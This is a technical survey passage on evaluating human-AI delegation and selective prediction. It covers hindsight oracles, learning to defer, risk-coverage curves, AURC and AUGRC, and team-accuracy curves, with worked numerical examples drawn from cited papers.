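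Repeated answers are harder to get from people, who remember what they said last time, so researchers can ask several people instead. In an experiment on combining predictions, Nalisnick and colleagues used a dataset with about six people's answers per image and treated the spread of those answers as one person's uncertainty. This approach measures the chance that a randomly chosen person is right. If some people are consistently better on certain images, a rule that depends on who is on duty could beat a ceiling calculated from that chance.

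Another approach is to train a model to estimate each party's chance of being right on each item, then average the larger of the two estimates across items. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study the equivalent problem for yes-or-no classification, which is to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. They build on *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), in which several people label each item and the share choosing each label is used as its probability. The resulting estimate is too optimistic on average. Ushio and colleagues prove that with $m$ labels per item, this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ where one label is clearly more likely, but may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ where the two are nearly equally likely. In delegation,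 the corresponding problem arises on items where the two parties have nearly equal chances of being right.

Calibrated estimates can still be badly wrong about the ceiling, the best accuracy any policy could attain. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the items given a 70% chance of a correct answer are answered correctly. In the running example, giving the AI an 80% chance and the human a 65% chance on every image is calibrated. These estimates put the ceiling at 80%, but choosing between the AI and the human separately for clear and blurred images reaches 86%. An estimated ceiling can be checked by running the delegation rule based on the estimates on new items, because the true ceiling must be at least as high as the rule's accuracy there, apart from sampling error.

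### How finely the rule must distinguish items

Nalisnick and colleagues study a rule that compares the AI's stated confidence with an estimate of the human's chance of being right, calibrated within groups of items. They prove that this rule achieves the best attainable accuracy if and only if the groups are fine enough to distinguish the items on which the human is better.

The estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the AI's confidence. In the example of clear and blurred images, if the AI's confidence was 92% on clear images and 44% on blurred ones, a rule that estimated the human's accuracy at 65% on every image would still choose correctly.

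Coarse groups lower the team's accuracy when they mix items on which the human is better than the AI with items on which the human is worse. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of both chest and hand X-rays, while a radiologist is right on 90% of chest X-rays and 40% of hand X-rays. If the two kinds are equally common, a rule that groups them together estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 65%. That estimate is calibrated, but because it is below the AI's 70%, the rule never defers to the radiologist and the team scores 70%. A rule that separates the two kinds sends the chest X-rays to the radiologist, and the team scores 80%.

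The more specialised the human's knowledge, the finer the groups have to be. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that a delegation rule detailed enough to track a real expert might absorb so much of the expert's knowledge that the expert becomes unnecessary. That doesn't always follow, since knowing that a radiologist is good at reading chest X-rays is much easier than reading one. Nalisnick and colleagues advise feeding the AI's output into the rule, as Madras and colleagues did but most later systems do not. The groups then automatically reflect differences in the AI's confidence.

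Making a delegation rule more detailed doesn't help if the human relies on information the rule cannot access. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of a certain kind of case. A doctor who knows the patient is right 95% of the time, and one who doesn't is right 55% of the time. If doctors know half of their patients but the system has no record of which, the rule can only use the doctors' average of 75%, so it defers every case and scores 75%. A rule with that record would defer only the familiar patients and score 82.5%. The first rule cannot close this 7.5-point gap, even though the gap isn't due to chance. Such a gap disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the human or the AI is more accurate.

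This is a problem for delegation because private information is often the reason to consult a human. If the AI made the best possible use of $x$, the human could beat it only by knowing something not in $x$. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining the two answers is more natural than delegating when the human and the AI know very different things. They prove their results on delegation but do not test them on real teams.

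### When the delegator cannot tell items apart

Human delegators have blind spots too, although letting the human choose would solve the doctor's problem, since doctors can tell which patients they know. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who sees some features of each case and an AI that sees others. Cases that look identical to the person form a category, and the person has to make the same choice for all of them.

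Their example has 16 equally likely cases arranged in a grid, and the answer to each is a number. The person can tell which row a case is in, and the AI can tell which column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Row 4** | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The penalty is the squared error. A person working alone does best by answering with the row average, which gives a penalty of zero in row 3 and 272 per case in the other rows. An AI trained on all the cases answers with the column averages, which are 14, 12, 40 and 10. Its penalty is 590 per case in row 3 but 70 to 78 elsewhere. The person therefore keeps row 3 and delegates the rest. The average penalty falls to 54.5, compared with 204 for the person alone and 202 for the AI alone.

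Some of these choices are still wrong. In row 1, column 1, the correct number is 8, and the person's answer of 12 is closer than the AI's 14. But the person can't tell this case from the others in row 1, where delegating is better on average. Someone who could see both rows and columns would keep three such cases, reducing the penalty to about 49. A delegator who sees only rows can't avoid the difference of nearly 6 points.

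Redesigning the AI helps far more. Since the person never delegates row 3, the AI can be trained on the other three rows alone, which cuts the team's penalty from 54.5 to 5.3. Working alone, this AI would have a higher penalty than the original (268 against 202) because it handles row 3 very badly. The best attainable rule therefore sets a limit only for a particular person and AI, and changing one of them can change that limit substantially.

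Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best AI for a given delegator is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Repeatedly retraining the AI on whatever people delegate to it can settle on an inferior design, although in their simulations the results were often close to the best. The model also assumes that people know whether they or the AI does better in each category and delegate accordingly. People who misjudge this would add avoidable regret.

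### Calibrated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever party is more confident can make the team less accurate than either member. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each party reports a calibrated probability. Any fixed formula that turns those reports into a decision, and is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate party, must essentially always follow the same party. The only real exception is when another party is completely certain.

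The following example uses the construction in their proof. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill:

| Patients | Truth | AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | healthy | 90% | 20% |
| 36 | ill | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | ill | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | healthy | 20% | 90% |
| 36 | ill | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | ill | 20% | 100% |
| 18 | ill | 100% | 100% |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. The AI gives 40 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 36 of them are. It gives 5 patients a 20% chance, and 1 of them is ill. The doctor's record is the same. Each is wrong about 5 patients, so each is 95% accurate. When one gives a patient 90% and the other gives 20%, following the more confident party means believing the 90%. This is wrong for all 8 healthy patients they disagree about, so the team is 92% accurate.

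The AI's estimate of 90% is accurate on average across the 40 patients who receive it, but it is too high for the 4 whom the doctor puts at 20%. Those 4 are the patients for whom the choice between the AI and the doctor matters. Anyone with records of both estimates and the true diagnoses would notice that patients with this pair of estimates are always healthy, and could then diagnose all 100 patients correctly.

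The theorem is consistent with Mozannar and Sontag's rule, because that rule compares two probabilities based on the same information, whereas in the theorem each party's confidence reflects only what that party can see. Applying the rule requires data on how both parties perform on the same items, which is why Peng and colleagues see promise in learning to defer. Without such data, they suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other overrule it only when certain, as automated line calls do in tennis.

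### Regret in online learning

So far, the chances of being right have been known or estimated in advance. Online learning researchers study systems that learn as they go, like those of Montreuil and colleagues, and usually measure regret against a benchmark that is easier to match than the hindsight oracle.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model backed by human experts who are always right but have limited time. For each query, the system receives only a confidence level, such as how many of the model's repeated answers agree, and either accepts the answer or sends the query to the experts' queue. Wrong answers, expert reviews and waiting are all penalized, so deferring becomes less attractive as the queue grows.

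The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at the start, and the system receives the correct answer to a query only after deferring it to an expert. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy at some level, it stops deferring those queries and never receives the answers that would correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm guards against this by using an accuracy estimate at the low end of what the evidence allows.

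Regret here is the system's expected cost minus that of the best policy that knows the model's accuracy at every confidence level. That policy sees the same confidence levels and faces the same queue, so it must treat two queries alike if they have the same level, queue and time left, even if the model is right on one and wrong on the other. As Saketos and colleagues point out, their regret therefore counts only the expected cost added by having to learn the accuracies, not what is lost because the levels are coarse. In the worst case, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so a hundred times as many queries would raise total regret about tenfold and cut regret per query to about a tenth.

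*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses a different benchmark, the best single rule in hindsight among those that score each option with a linear formula. The available experts may change from one round to the next. The regret per round again shrinks towards zero, but if no linear rule suits the problem, matching the best one is a modest achievement.

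A system can therefore have low regret in these papers and still be much less accurate than the hindsight oracle. In the example where the human and the AI are each right 80% of the time, a system that always used the AI would have no regret against the best attainable rule, but its expected accuracy would stay 16 points below the oracle's however long it ran.

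## Risk-coverage curves for a model that may decline to answer

The best attainable rule compares the AI's chance of being right on each item with the human's. Many systems use a simpler rule that needs only the AI's chance. The model answers when it is confident and declines otherwise. This arrangement is called selective prediction, and researchers usually score the model with a risk-coverage curve, which plots its error rate on the items it answers against its coverage.

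### Building the curve

To draw the curve, a researcher runs the model on labelled items and records a confidence score with each answer, such as the probability the model gives to its chosen option. The researcher then sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate, called the selective risk, for the top one, the top two, and so on down the list. In use, the model declines every item that scores below a confidence threshold, so the threshold sets the coverage.

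Suppose a model answers ten items and gets seven right. The last column shows the risk if the three errors had the lowest confidence scores.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
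| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.83 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.76 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.64 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

Selective risk can rise and then fall as coverage increases. The mistake ranked third by confidence raises it to 33%, and the next four answers, all correct, lower it to 14%. The confidence scores affect the curve only through their order, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

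### The area under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number. For $n$ items it is the average of the selective risks $R_k$ on the $k$ most confident answers:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

A smaller area under the risk-coverage curve is better. In the example, the area is 0.187, the average of the ten selective risks. If the confidence scores were random, the expected risk would be 30% at every coverage, for an area of 0.300.

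Even an ideal confidence score cannot bring the area under the risk-coverage curve down to zero, because at full coverage the model has to answer the items it gets wrong. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) therefore compares each curve with the best one possible in hindsight, obtained by declining every wrong answer before any right one. This is also an oracle, but it is weaker than the hindsight oracle for delegation because it can reorder the model's answers but can't replace a wrong one with a human's.

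With perfect ordering, a model whose overall error rate is $r$ makes no errors until coverage reaches $1-r$. At a higher coverage $c$, it has to answer $c-(1-r)$ of the items wrongly, so its selective risk is that amount divided by $c$. The area is then

$$\text{AURC}^* \approx \int_{1-r}^{1}\frac{c-(1-r)}{c}\,dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Geifman and colleagues' example is a neural network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, tested on 10,000 of them. It is wrong on about 29% of the photographs at full coverage, but on about 6% of the half it is most confident about. Perfect ordering would give zero risk up to 71% coverage and an area of 0.048. The formula gives 0.047 for exactly 29%, so the unrounded error rate must be slightly higher. The formula is an approximation for large samples. In the ten-item example it gives 0.050, while adding up the last column of the table gives 0.065.

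The excess area, or E-AURC, is the model's area minus the perfect-ordering area. In the example it is 0.187 − 0.065 = 0.122. Dividing by the excess area of a random ordering gives a normalised form:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}^*}$$

Zero now means perfect ordering and 1 means random ordering. The example's score is 0.122 / 0.235, or 0.52, so its ordering by confidence is about halfway between random and perfect. The score can exceed 1, and would be 2.4 if the three errors had been the three most confident answers.

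The normalised form is useful when the task is very hard. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, tested models that identify a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking candidates from a database. The main model's first choice was right for only 13% of the spectra, so its AURC would be high however good its confidence scores were. The best confidence score had a normalised AURC of 0.35. Scores based on the model's uncertainty about which substructures the molecule contained were between 0.92 and 0.94, barely better than chance. Counting the candidates did much better, at 0.55.

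### How confident errors dominate the area

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept selective risk as a measure at a single threshold. If the model reads a patient's scan instead of declining, the patient would want to know how often such readings are wrong. They object to averaging selective risk over all thresholds, because its denominator, the number of items answered, changes from one threshold to the next. In the example, the mistake on the third-ranked item adds a third to the selective risk when the model answers three items, but only a tenth when it answers all ten.

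An error in position $t$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk at every step $k$ from $t$ to $n$, so its contribution to the AURC is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{t}+\frac{1}{t+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The errors in third, eighth and tenth place contribute 0.143, 0.034 and 0.010. One error therefore accounts for 77% of the area.

Because of this weighting, two models can have different AURCs even if they have the same AUROC for detecting failures, a more familiar measure. This AUROC is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and 6 are in the wrong order because the error in third place outranks five right answers and the one in eighth place outranks one. If the errors were in sixth, seventh and eighth place instead, each would outrank two right answers, so 6 pairs would still be in the wrong order, but the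 AURC would fall from 0.187 to 0.146.

Traub and colleagues constructed a case in which a model with lower accuracy and more misordered pairs than another had the better AURC. They found the same reversal on a standard set of 10,000 photographs, where one method was more accurate than another and ordered its answers better but had a worse AURC because of a handful of very confident errors. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC may have penalised the method most heavily for labelling mistakes.

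An organisation that will let the model answer only the 20% of items it is most confident about has reason to give confident errors extra weight. But it would learn more from the selective risk at 20% coverage than from an average over all coverage levels.

E-AURC also still depends on the model's overall accuracy, an effect that subtracting the perfect-ordering area was meant to remove. By the formula above, a random ordering has an excess area of $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. That is 0.049 for a model with a 5% error rate and 0.250 for one with a 30% error rate, though both sets of confidence scores are equally uninformative. The normalised form gives both a 1, but Traub and colleagues point out that it still gives confident errors the same disproportionate weight.

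### An area based on undetected errors

Their replacement, generalised risk, is the number of errors among the answered items divided by the total number of items, answered or not, so the denominator stays fixed as coverage changes. The average of generalised risk over all coverages is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC).

An error in position $t$ now adds $1/n$ at each of the $n-t+1$ steps from $t$ onwards. That number of steps is also the number of answers at or below the error in the ranking: the error itself, any less confident errors and any less confident right answers. Adding this up over all $E$ errors counts every misordered pair once, every pair of errors once and every error once. With $M$ misordered pairs,

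$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[M + \frac{E(E+1)}{2}\right]$$

In the example, the score is (6 + 6) / 100 = 0.12. Averaged over the ten possible coverages, the model gives a wrong answer on 12% of all items. Moving the errors to sixth, seventh and eighth place leaves the score at 0.12 because $M$ is still 6.

For a large sample and a model with accuracy $a$, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

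The first term is the penalty for misordered pairs, and the second is the score with perfect ordering. Improving either the accuracy or the ordering while the other stays the same always lowers the total, which is not true of AURC. The first term depends on accuracy only through the factor $a(1-a)$, so dividing by that factor gives a measure of ordering alone.

Traub and colleagues also interpret AUGRC as the probability that, of two items drawn at random, both are errors, or only one is an error and it has the higher confidence. The correct value of this probability is twice the AUGRC, since either item can be the error.

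The choice of measure affects which methods look best. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. Papers from 2026 still commonly use AURC and E-AURC.

### Estimating the area from a sample

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, treat the AURC of a test set as an estimate of the AURC for the whole population of items. They show that the population AURC is an error rate in which each item has a weight of $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the share of items on which the model is at least as confident. The weights average 1 and have no upper limit. An item in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6.

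In a sample, the item in position $t$ gets the weight $1/t + 1/(t+1) + \dots + 1/n$. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the sample AURC both as the average of selective risks and as the weighted sum of errors. The estimate is slightly biased because an item's position in a sample only approximates its position in the population. Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$, slightly more slowly than the error of an ordinary average.

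They checked this by splitting large test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 items. As the batches grew, the estimates approached the AURC of the full test set. SELE, an alternative that other researchers had proposed as an easily computed lower bound, stayed too low, and doubling it usually made it too high. Because the experiment treated the full test set as the population, it didn't measure how far the test set's AURC might be from the true population value.

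One confident error can matter a great deal in a small test set. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single model with the average of two models on 917 images of cervical cells. Averaging raised accuracy from 96.6% to 97.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but it cut the AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and lowered it in all five parts of the data.

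On all the test images combined, the averaged model made no errors until it had answered 72.8% of them, while the single model made its first error at 18.3%. The 18.3% figure depends on one image. By the formula for an error's contribution, that image also accounts for about a quarter of the single model's AURC on the combined images (0.0072), although the model made 31 errors in all. The averaged model's lower AURC in every part of the data is therefore better evidence for averaging than the difference in error-free coverage.

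The averaged model also missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single model. The averaged model made fewer errors in total because it raised fewer false alarms. AURC weights both kinds of error equally, though in cancer screening a missed abnormality is usually worse than a false alarm.

### Why models fall short of perfect ordering

Albzour and Lam's averaged model ordered its answers better than the single model did, even though its confidence values were less accurate. Its average calibration error, the typical difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 3.4 percentage points, against 2.5 for the single model. Calibration and ordering are separate properties, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines which changes to a model improve the ordering.

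They measure the shortfall separately at each coverage. Their selective classification gap is the accuracy that perfect ordering would give on the answered items minus the accuracy the model achieves there. In the ten-item example, the gap is 20 points at 50% coverage and 12.5 points at 80%. Its average over all coverages is the E-AURC. Rabanser and Papernot give an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

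| Term | What it measures | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Errors on answered items that even the best possible classifier would make | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation error | How much less accurate the model is than that classifier on the answered items | A larger or better pretrained model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong items instead of those most likely to be right | Ensembles, or a separate model that predicts errors |
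| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a finite test set | More validation data |
| Optimisation and shift | Imperfect training, and differences between training data and the data in use | Adapting the model to the new data |

Ranking error resembles avoidable regret, since it compares the model with an ordering by the true chances of being right rather than by which answers turned out to be right. The five terms in the table are better read as possible causes of the gap than as parts that add up to it. At full coverage the gap is always zero, because the model declines nothing, yet the first two terms add up to the model's entire error rate. Rabanser and Papernot also note that one change can affect several terms at once.

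The experiments varied one cause at a time. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, adding noise or using a simpler model moved the curve further below perfect ordering. Photographs on which human labellers disagreed had the same effect as noise. The gap also grew as photographs were corrupted more severely, and when a cancer detector trained on slides from some hospitals was tested on slides from another.

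To test the effect of calibration, they compared ordinary confidence scores with scores adjusted by temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by changing a single number. The adjustment made the confidence values more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. An adjustment can change the gap only if it changes how the answers are ordered by confidence, and temperature scaling seldom does, though it can when there are three or more options. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changes the order.

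Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict a model's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts the errors better than the model's own confidence does, the ordering has room to improve. On the 100-class photographs and on pictures of cars, this test showed considerable room for improvement in models with ordinary or temperature-scaled confidence, but little in the ensembles.

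A smaller set of tests used Gemma 3, a family of language models, on multiple-choice questions. E-AURC was lower for the 12-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one, falling from 0.114 to 0.091 on science questions and from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects. But E-AURC depends on accuracy, and the larger model was more accurate without being better at telling which of its answers were wrong. Dividing each figure by the excess area of a random ordering at the same accuracy gives 0.35 for both models on the science questions. On MMLU, it gives 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger.

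The smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the quarter where people and language models agreed least. A random ordering has an expected E-AURC of at most about 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy, so the normalised score on the second group was at least 0.86. The model's confidence was little help in deciding which of those questions to decline.

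### Comparing models at the same coverage

Some language models learn during training when to abstain, so each has a single coverage and appears on the plot as a point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why such points are hard to compare. One model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second more right ones, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

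Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold of an ordinary model until its coverage matches that of the abstention-trained one, and then compare their selective risks. They split the risk at coverage $c$ exactly:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$r_0$ is the starting model's error rate on all questions. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong. In the ten-item example at 70% coverage, the answers are unchanged and the starting model got two of the three declined questions wrong, so the risk is 0.3/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7)(2/3) = 1/7, or 14%.

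TruthRL is a system trained to abstain, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined. This share was 59.5% when questions were declined by thresholding the starting model's own probabilities, and 84.6% when they were declined using a score based on how much repeated answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

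Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold for abstaining afterwards. At matched coverage, these models' selective risk was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, though it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It was 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other methods that train models to abstain, and users could still change the coverage by adjusting the threshold.

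Other recent papers report both an area and results at settings that might be used in practice. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests scientific reasoning, reports the AURC and the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports E-AURC and a measure of how far the actual error rate is from the target when the threshold is set to meet it. Jürgens and colleagues choose the threshold on half of their test data, using a method that keeps the chance of exceeding the target error rate below 0.1%, provided new spectra resemble those used to choose the threshold.

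### What happens to declined items

None of these measures scores an item after the model declines it. If the model in the ten-item example answers seven items, it gets six right and declines three, one of which it would have got right. The final total could then range from nine, if a person answers all three declined items correctly, to six, if the person gets them all wrong, which is one fewer than the model would score alone. The selective risk is 14% in both cases. Albzour and Lam describe declining as referral to a cytopathologist, but their experiment doesn't include a cytopathologist's answers for the referred images.

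Even perfect ordering can be a poor guide to which items to hand to a person. Suppose the person has time for only one of the ten items and could correct only one of the model's three errors. Declining any of the three gives the same selective risk, 2/9, but only handing over the one the person can correct raises the number of right answers from seven to eight. Identifying that item requires the person's answers as well as the model's, and curves of team accuracy take both into account.

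## Curves of team accuracy against the AI's share of the work

A risk-coverage curve leaves out every item the model declines. If a researcher also has a person's answer to each item, they can measure the team's accuracy at each coverage level, from the AI doing all the work to the human doing all of it.

### Building the curve

The researcher scores each item by the human's estimated advantage, which is the human's chance of being right minus the AI's. The AI starts with every item. The researcher then hands items to the human one at a time, from the largest estimated advantage to the smallest, and recalculates team accuracy after each.

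The table does this for the ten items from the risk-coverage example, with a human's answers added. The AI alone gets seven right and the human alone gets six. Each row adds one more deferred item, identified by the AI's confidence in it.

| Coverage | Item just deferred (AI's confidence) | Human's estimated chance | Estimated advantage | AI | Human | Team accuracy | Team accuracy if the AI's least confident answers go first |
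|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | | | | | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 | +0.26 | wrong | right | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 | wrong | wrong | 80% | 60% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 | right | wrong | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | wrong | right | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.70 | −0.06 | right | right | 80% | 70% |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.75 | −0.08 | right | right | 80% | 60% |
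| 30% | 0.92 | 0.80 | −0.12 | right | right | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.85 | −0.14 | right | right | 80% | 70% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.60 | −0.28 | right | wrong | 70% | 60% |
| 0% | 0.97 | 0.50 | −0.47 | right | wrong | 60% | 60% |

In the last column, the AI defers its least confident items first, as a selective predictor would, and the team never beats the AI alone. The human gets the AI's two least confident items wrong, while the AI gets one of them right, so deferring both loses one right answer.

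If the estimated chances are accurate, ranking by advantage is the best order at every coverage at once. When the human handles a set $D$ of the $n$ items, the expected team accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_A(x_i) + \sum_{i\in D}\big(p_H(x_i)-p_A(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first sum doesn't depend on who handles which item. For a given $k$, the second sum is largest when $D$ contains the $k$ items with the largest advantages. The curve therefore rises while the next item's advantage is positive and falls afterwards. Its peak is the accuracy of the best attainable rule.

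Soen and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the advantage. The first is to train a model to predict the difference between the expert's and the AI's results on an item, which is +1, 0 or −1. The second is to predict how confident the expert would be and compare that with the AI's confidence.

A system can sort a whole test set by score only after all the items have arrived. In use, items arrive one at a time, so the system needs a fixed score threshold. Soen and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the desired deferral rate on separate validation data.

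### Sweeping a threshold or retraining

Some training methods include a penalty for using human time in the objective. Soen and colleagues start from an objective that adds a penalty $c$ for every deferred item to the team's expected loss. Training with one value of $c$ produces one system with a single coverage and accuracy, which is one point on the plot. In the worst case, each further point requires retraining the deferral rule from scratch with another value of $c$.

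The result is a scatter of points whose coverages the researcher can't choose in advance, and two costs may produce nearly the same coverage. Chance differences between training runs can also put one point above its neighbour. If one method's points lie at 62% and 88% coverage and another's at 70% and 95%, comparing the two at equal coverage requires interpolating between points.

A straight line can fill the gap between two points because an organisation with two systems can choose at random, for each item, which system's allocation to follow. Its expected coverage and accuracy then lie on that line, at a position set by how often it uses each system.

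Sweeping the threshold of one scorer avoids the scatter, but a scorer trained for one setting may work poorly at others. Soen and colleagues prove guarantees only for a fixed cost and its matching threshold, though their method performed well across deferral rates in tests. A system trained for 60% coverage can also have a very different curve from the same system trained for 20%. A researcher who draws both curves on the test data and publishes the higher one will overstate the method's accuracy.

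### The random-allocation line and the oracle curve

The points at the two ends of a team curve are the accuracies of the AI alone, $A$, and of the human alone, $H$. They depend on the parties and not on the policy. Allocating items by chance, so that the AI gets a share $c$ of them, has an expected accuracy of

$$\text{random}(c) = cA + (1-c)H$$

This is the random-allocation line. A policy on this line chooses items no better than chance, even if its accuracy is well above the human's.

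For the upper limit, let $O$ be the hindsight oracle's accuracy, $s_A$ the share of items that only the AI gets right and $s_H$ the share that only the human gets right. To reach $O$, the AI has to handle all of the first group and the human all of the second. If the coverage is below $s_A$, the AI has no room for $s_A - c$ of its items, and the human gets each of those wrong. If the human's share, $1-c$, is below $s_H$, the human has no room for $s_H-(1-c)$ items and the AI gets those wrong. The best possible accuracy at coverage $c$ is therefore

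$$\text{oracle}(c) = O - \max(0,\ s_A - c) - \max\big(0,\ s_H-(1-c)\big)$$

In the running example of 100 items, $O$ is 90%, $s_A$ is 25% and $s_H$ is 10%. The oracle curve rises from 65% at zero coverage to 90% at 25% coverage, stays level until 90% coverage, and then falls to 80% at full coverage.

*Gatekeeper* (2025) draws a different "ideal" curve for a small model that passes items to a larger one. Accuracy rises in a straight line until all the small model's errors have gone to the large model, and then stays at the large model's accuracy. In the running example, with the human as the small model and the AI as the large one, this curve would level off at 80%. The policy that gives the human 20 items scores 84%, which is above what *Gatekeeper* presents as an upper bound. The bound holds only if the large model gets right everything the small one does, which may be roughly true of two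 sizes of the same model but is a bad assumption about a person and an AI.

### The share of the gap closed at a given coverage

With both reference lines in place, a policy's choice of items can be scored at its own coverage:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{team accuracy} - \text{random}(c)}{\text{oracle}(c)-\text{random}(c)}$$

The policy with 84% accuracy has a coverage of 80%. At that coverage, random allocation scores 77% and the oracle scores 90%, so the policy closes 7 of the 13 points between them, or 54%. Random allocation scores 75.5% when the human gets 30 items. Of the two policies that gave the human that many, the one that chose them well closes 66% of the gap, and the one that chose them badly closes −24% because it scores below random allocation.

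The 84% policy achieved 40% of the oracle's gain over the AI alone. This is lower than its share of the gap closed because the AI alone is more accurate than random allocation. The two measures can also have opposite signs. A policy that scored 79% at 80% coverage would close 2 of the 13 points between random allocation and the oracle but still be less accurate than the AI alone. The share of the gap closed measures how well the policy chose which items to give the human, given how many it gave, but not whether involving the human was worthwhile.

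A target of 100% is also unrealistic. The table includes the best rule for a chooser who can see only whether an image is clear or blurred. This rule defers the blurred images to the human first, because the human reads those better than the AI does, and then the clear ones.

| Coverage | Random allocation | Best rule for clear and blurred images | Oracle | Share of gap closed by the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
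| 0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65% | undefined |
| 25% | 68.8% | 72.0% | 90% | 15% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 79.0% | 90% | 37% |
| 75% | 76.3% | 86.0% | 90% | 71% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 84.8% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 90% | 34% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80% | undefined |

At 80% coverage, this chooser could expect to close at most 60% of the gap between random and oracle allocation, so the policy's 54% is close to the limit. The same 54% at 75% coverage would leave much more room for improvement. Near 0% or 100% coverage, the random and oracle lines almost meet, so the share of the gap closed becomes unstable.

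### Areas under team curves

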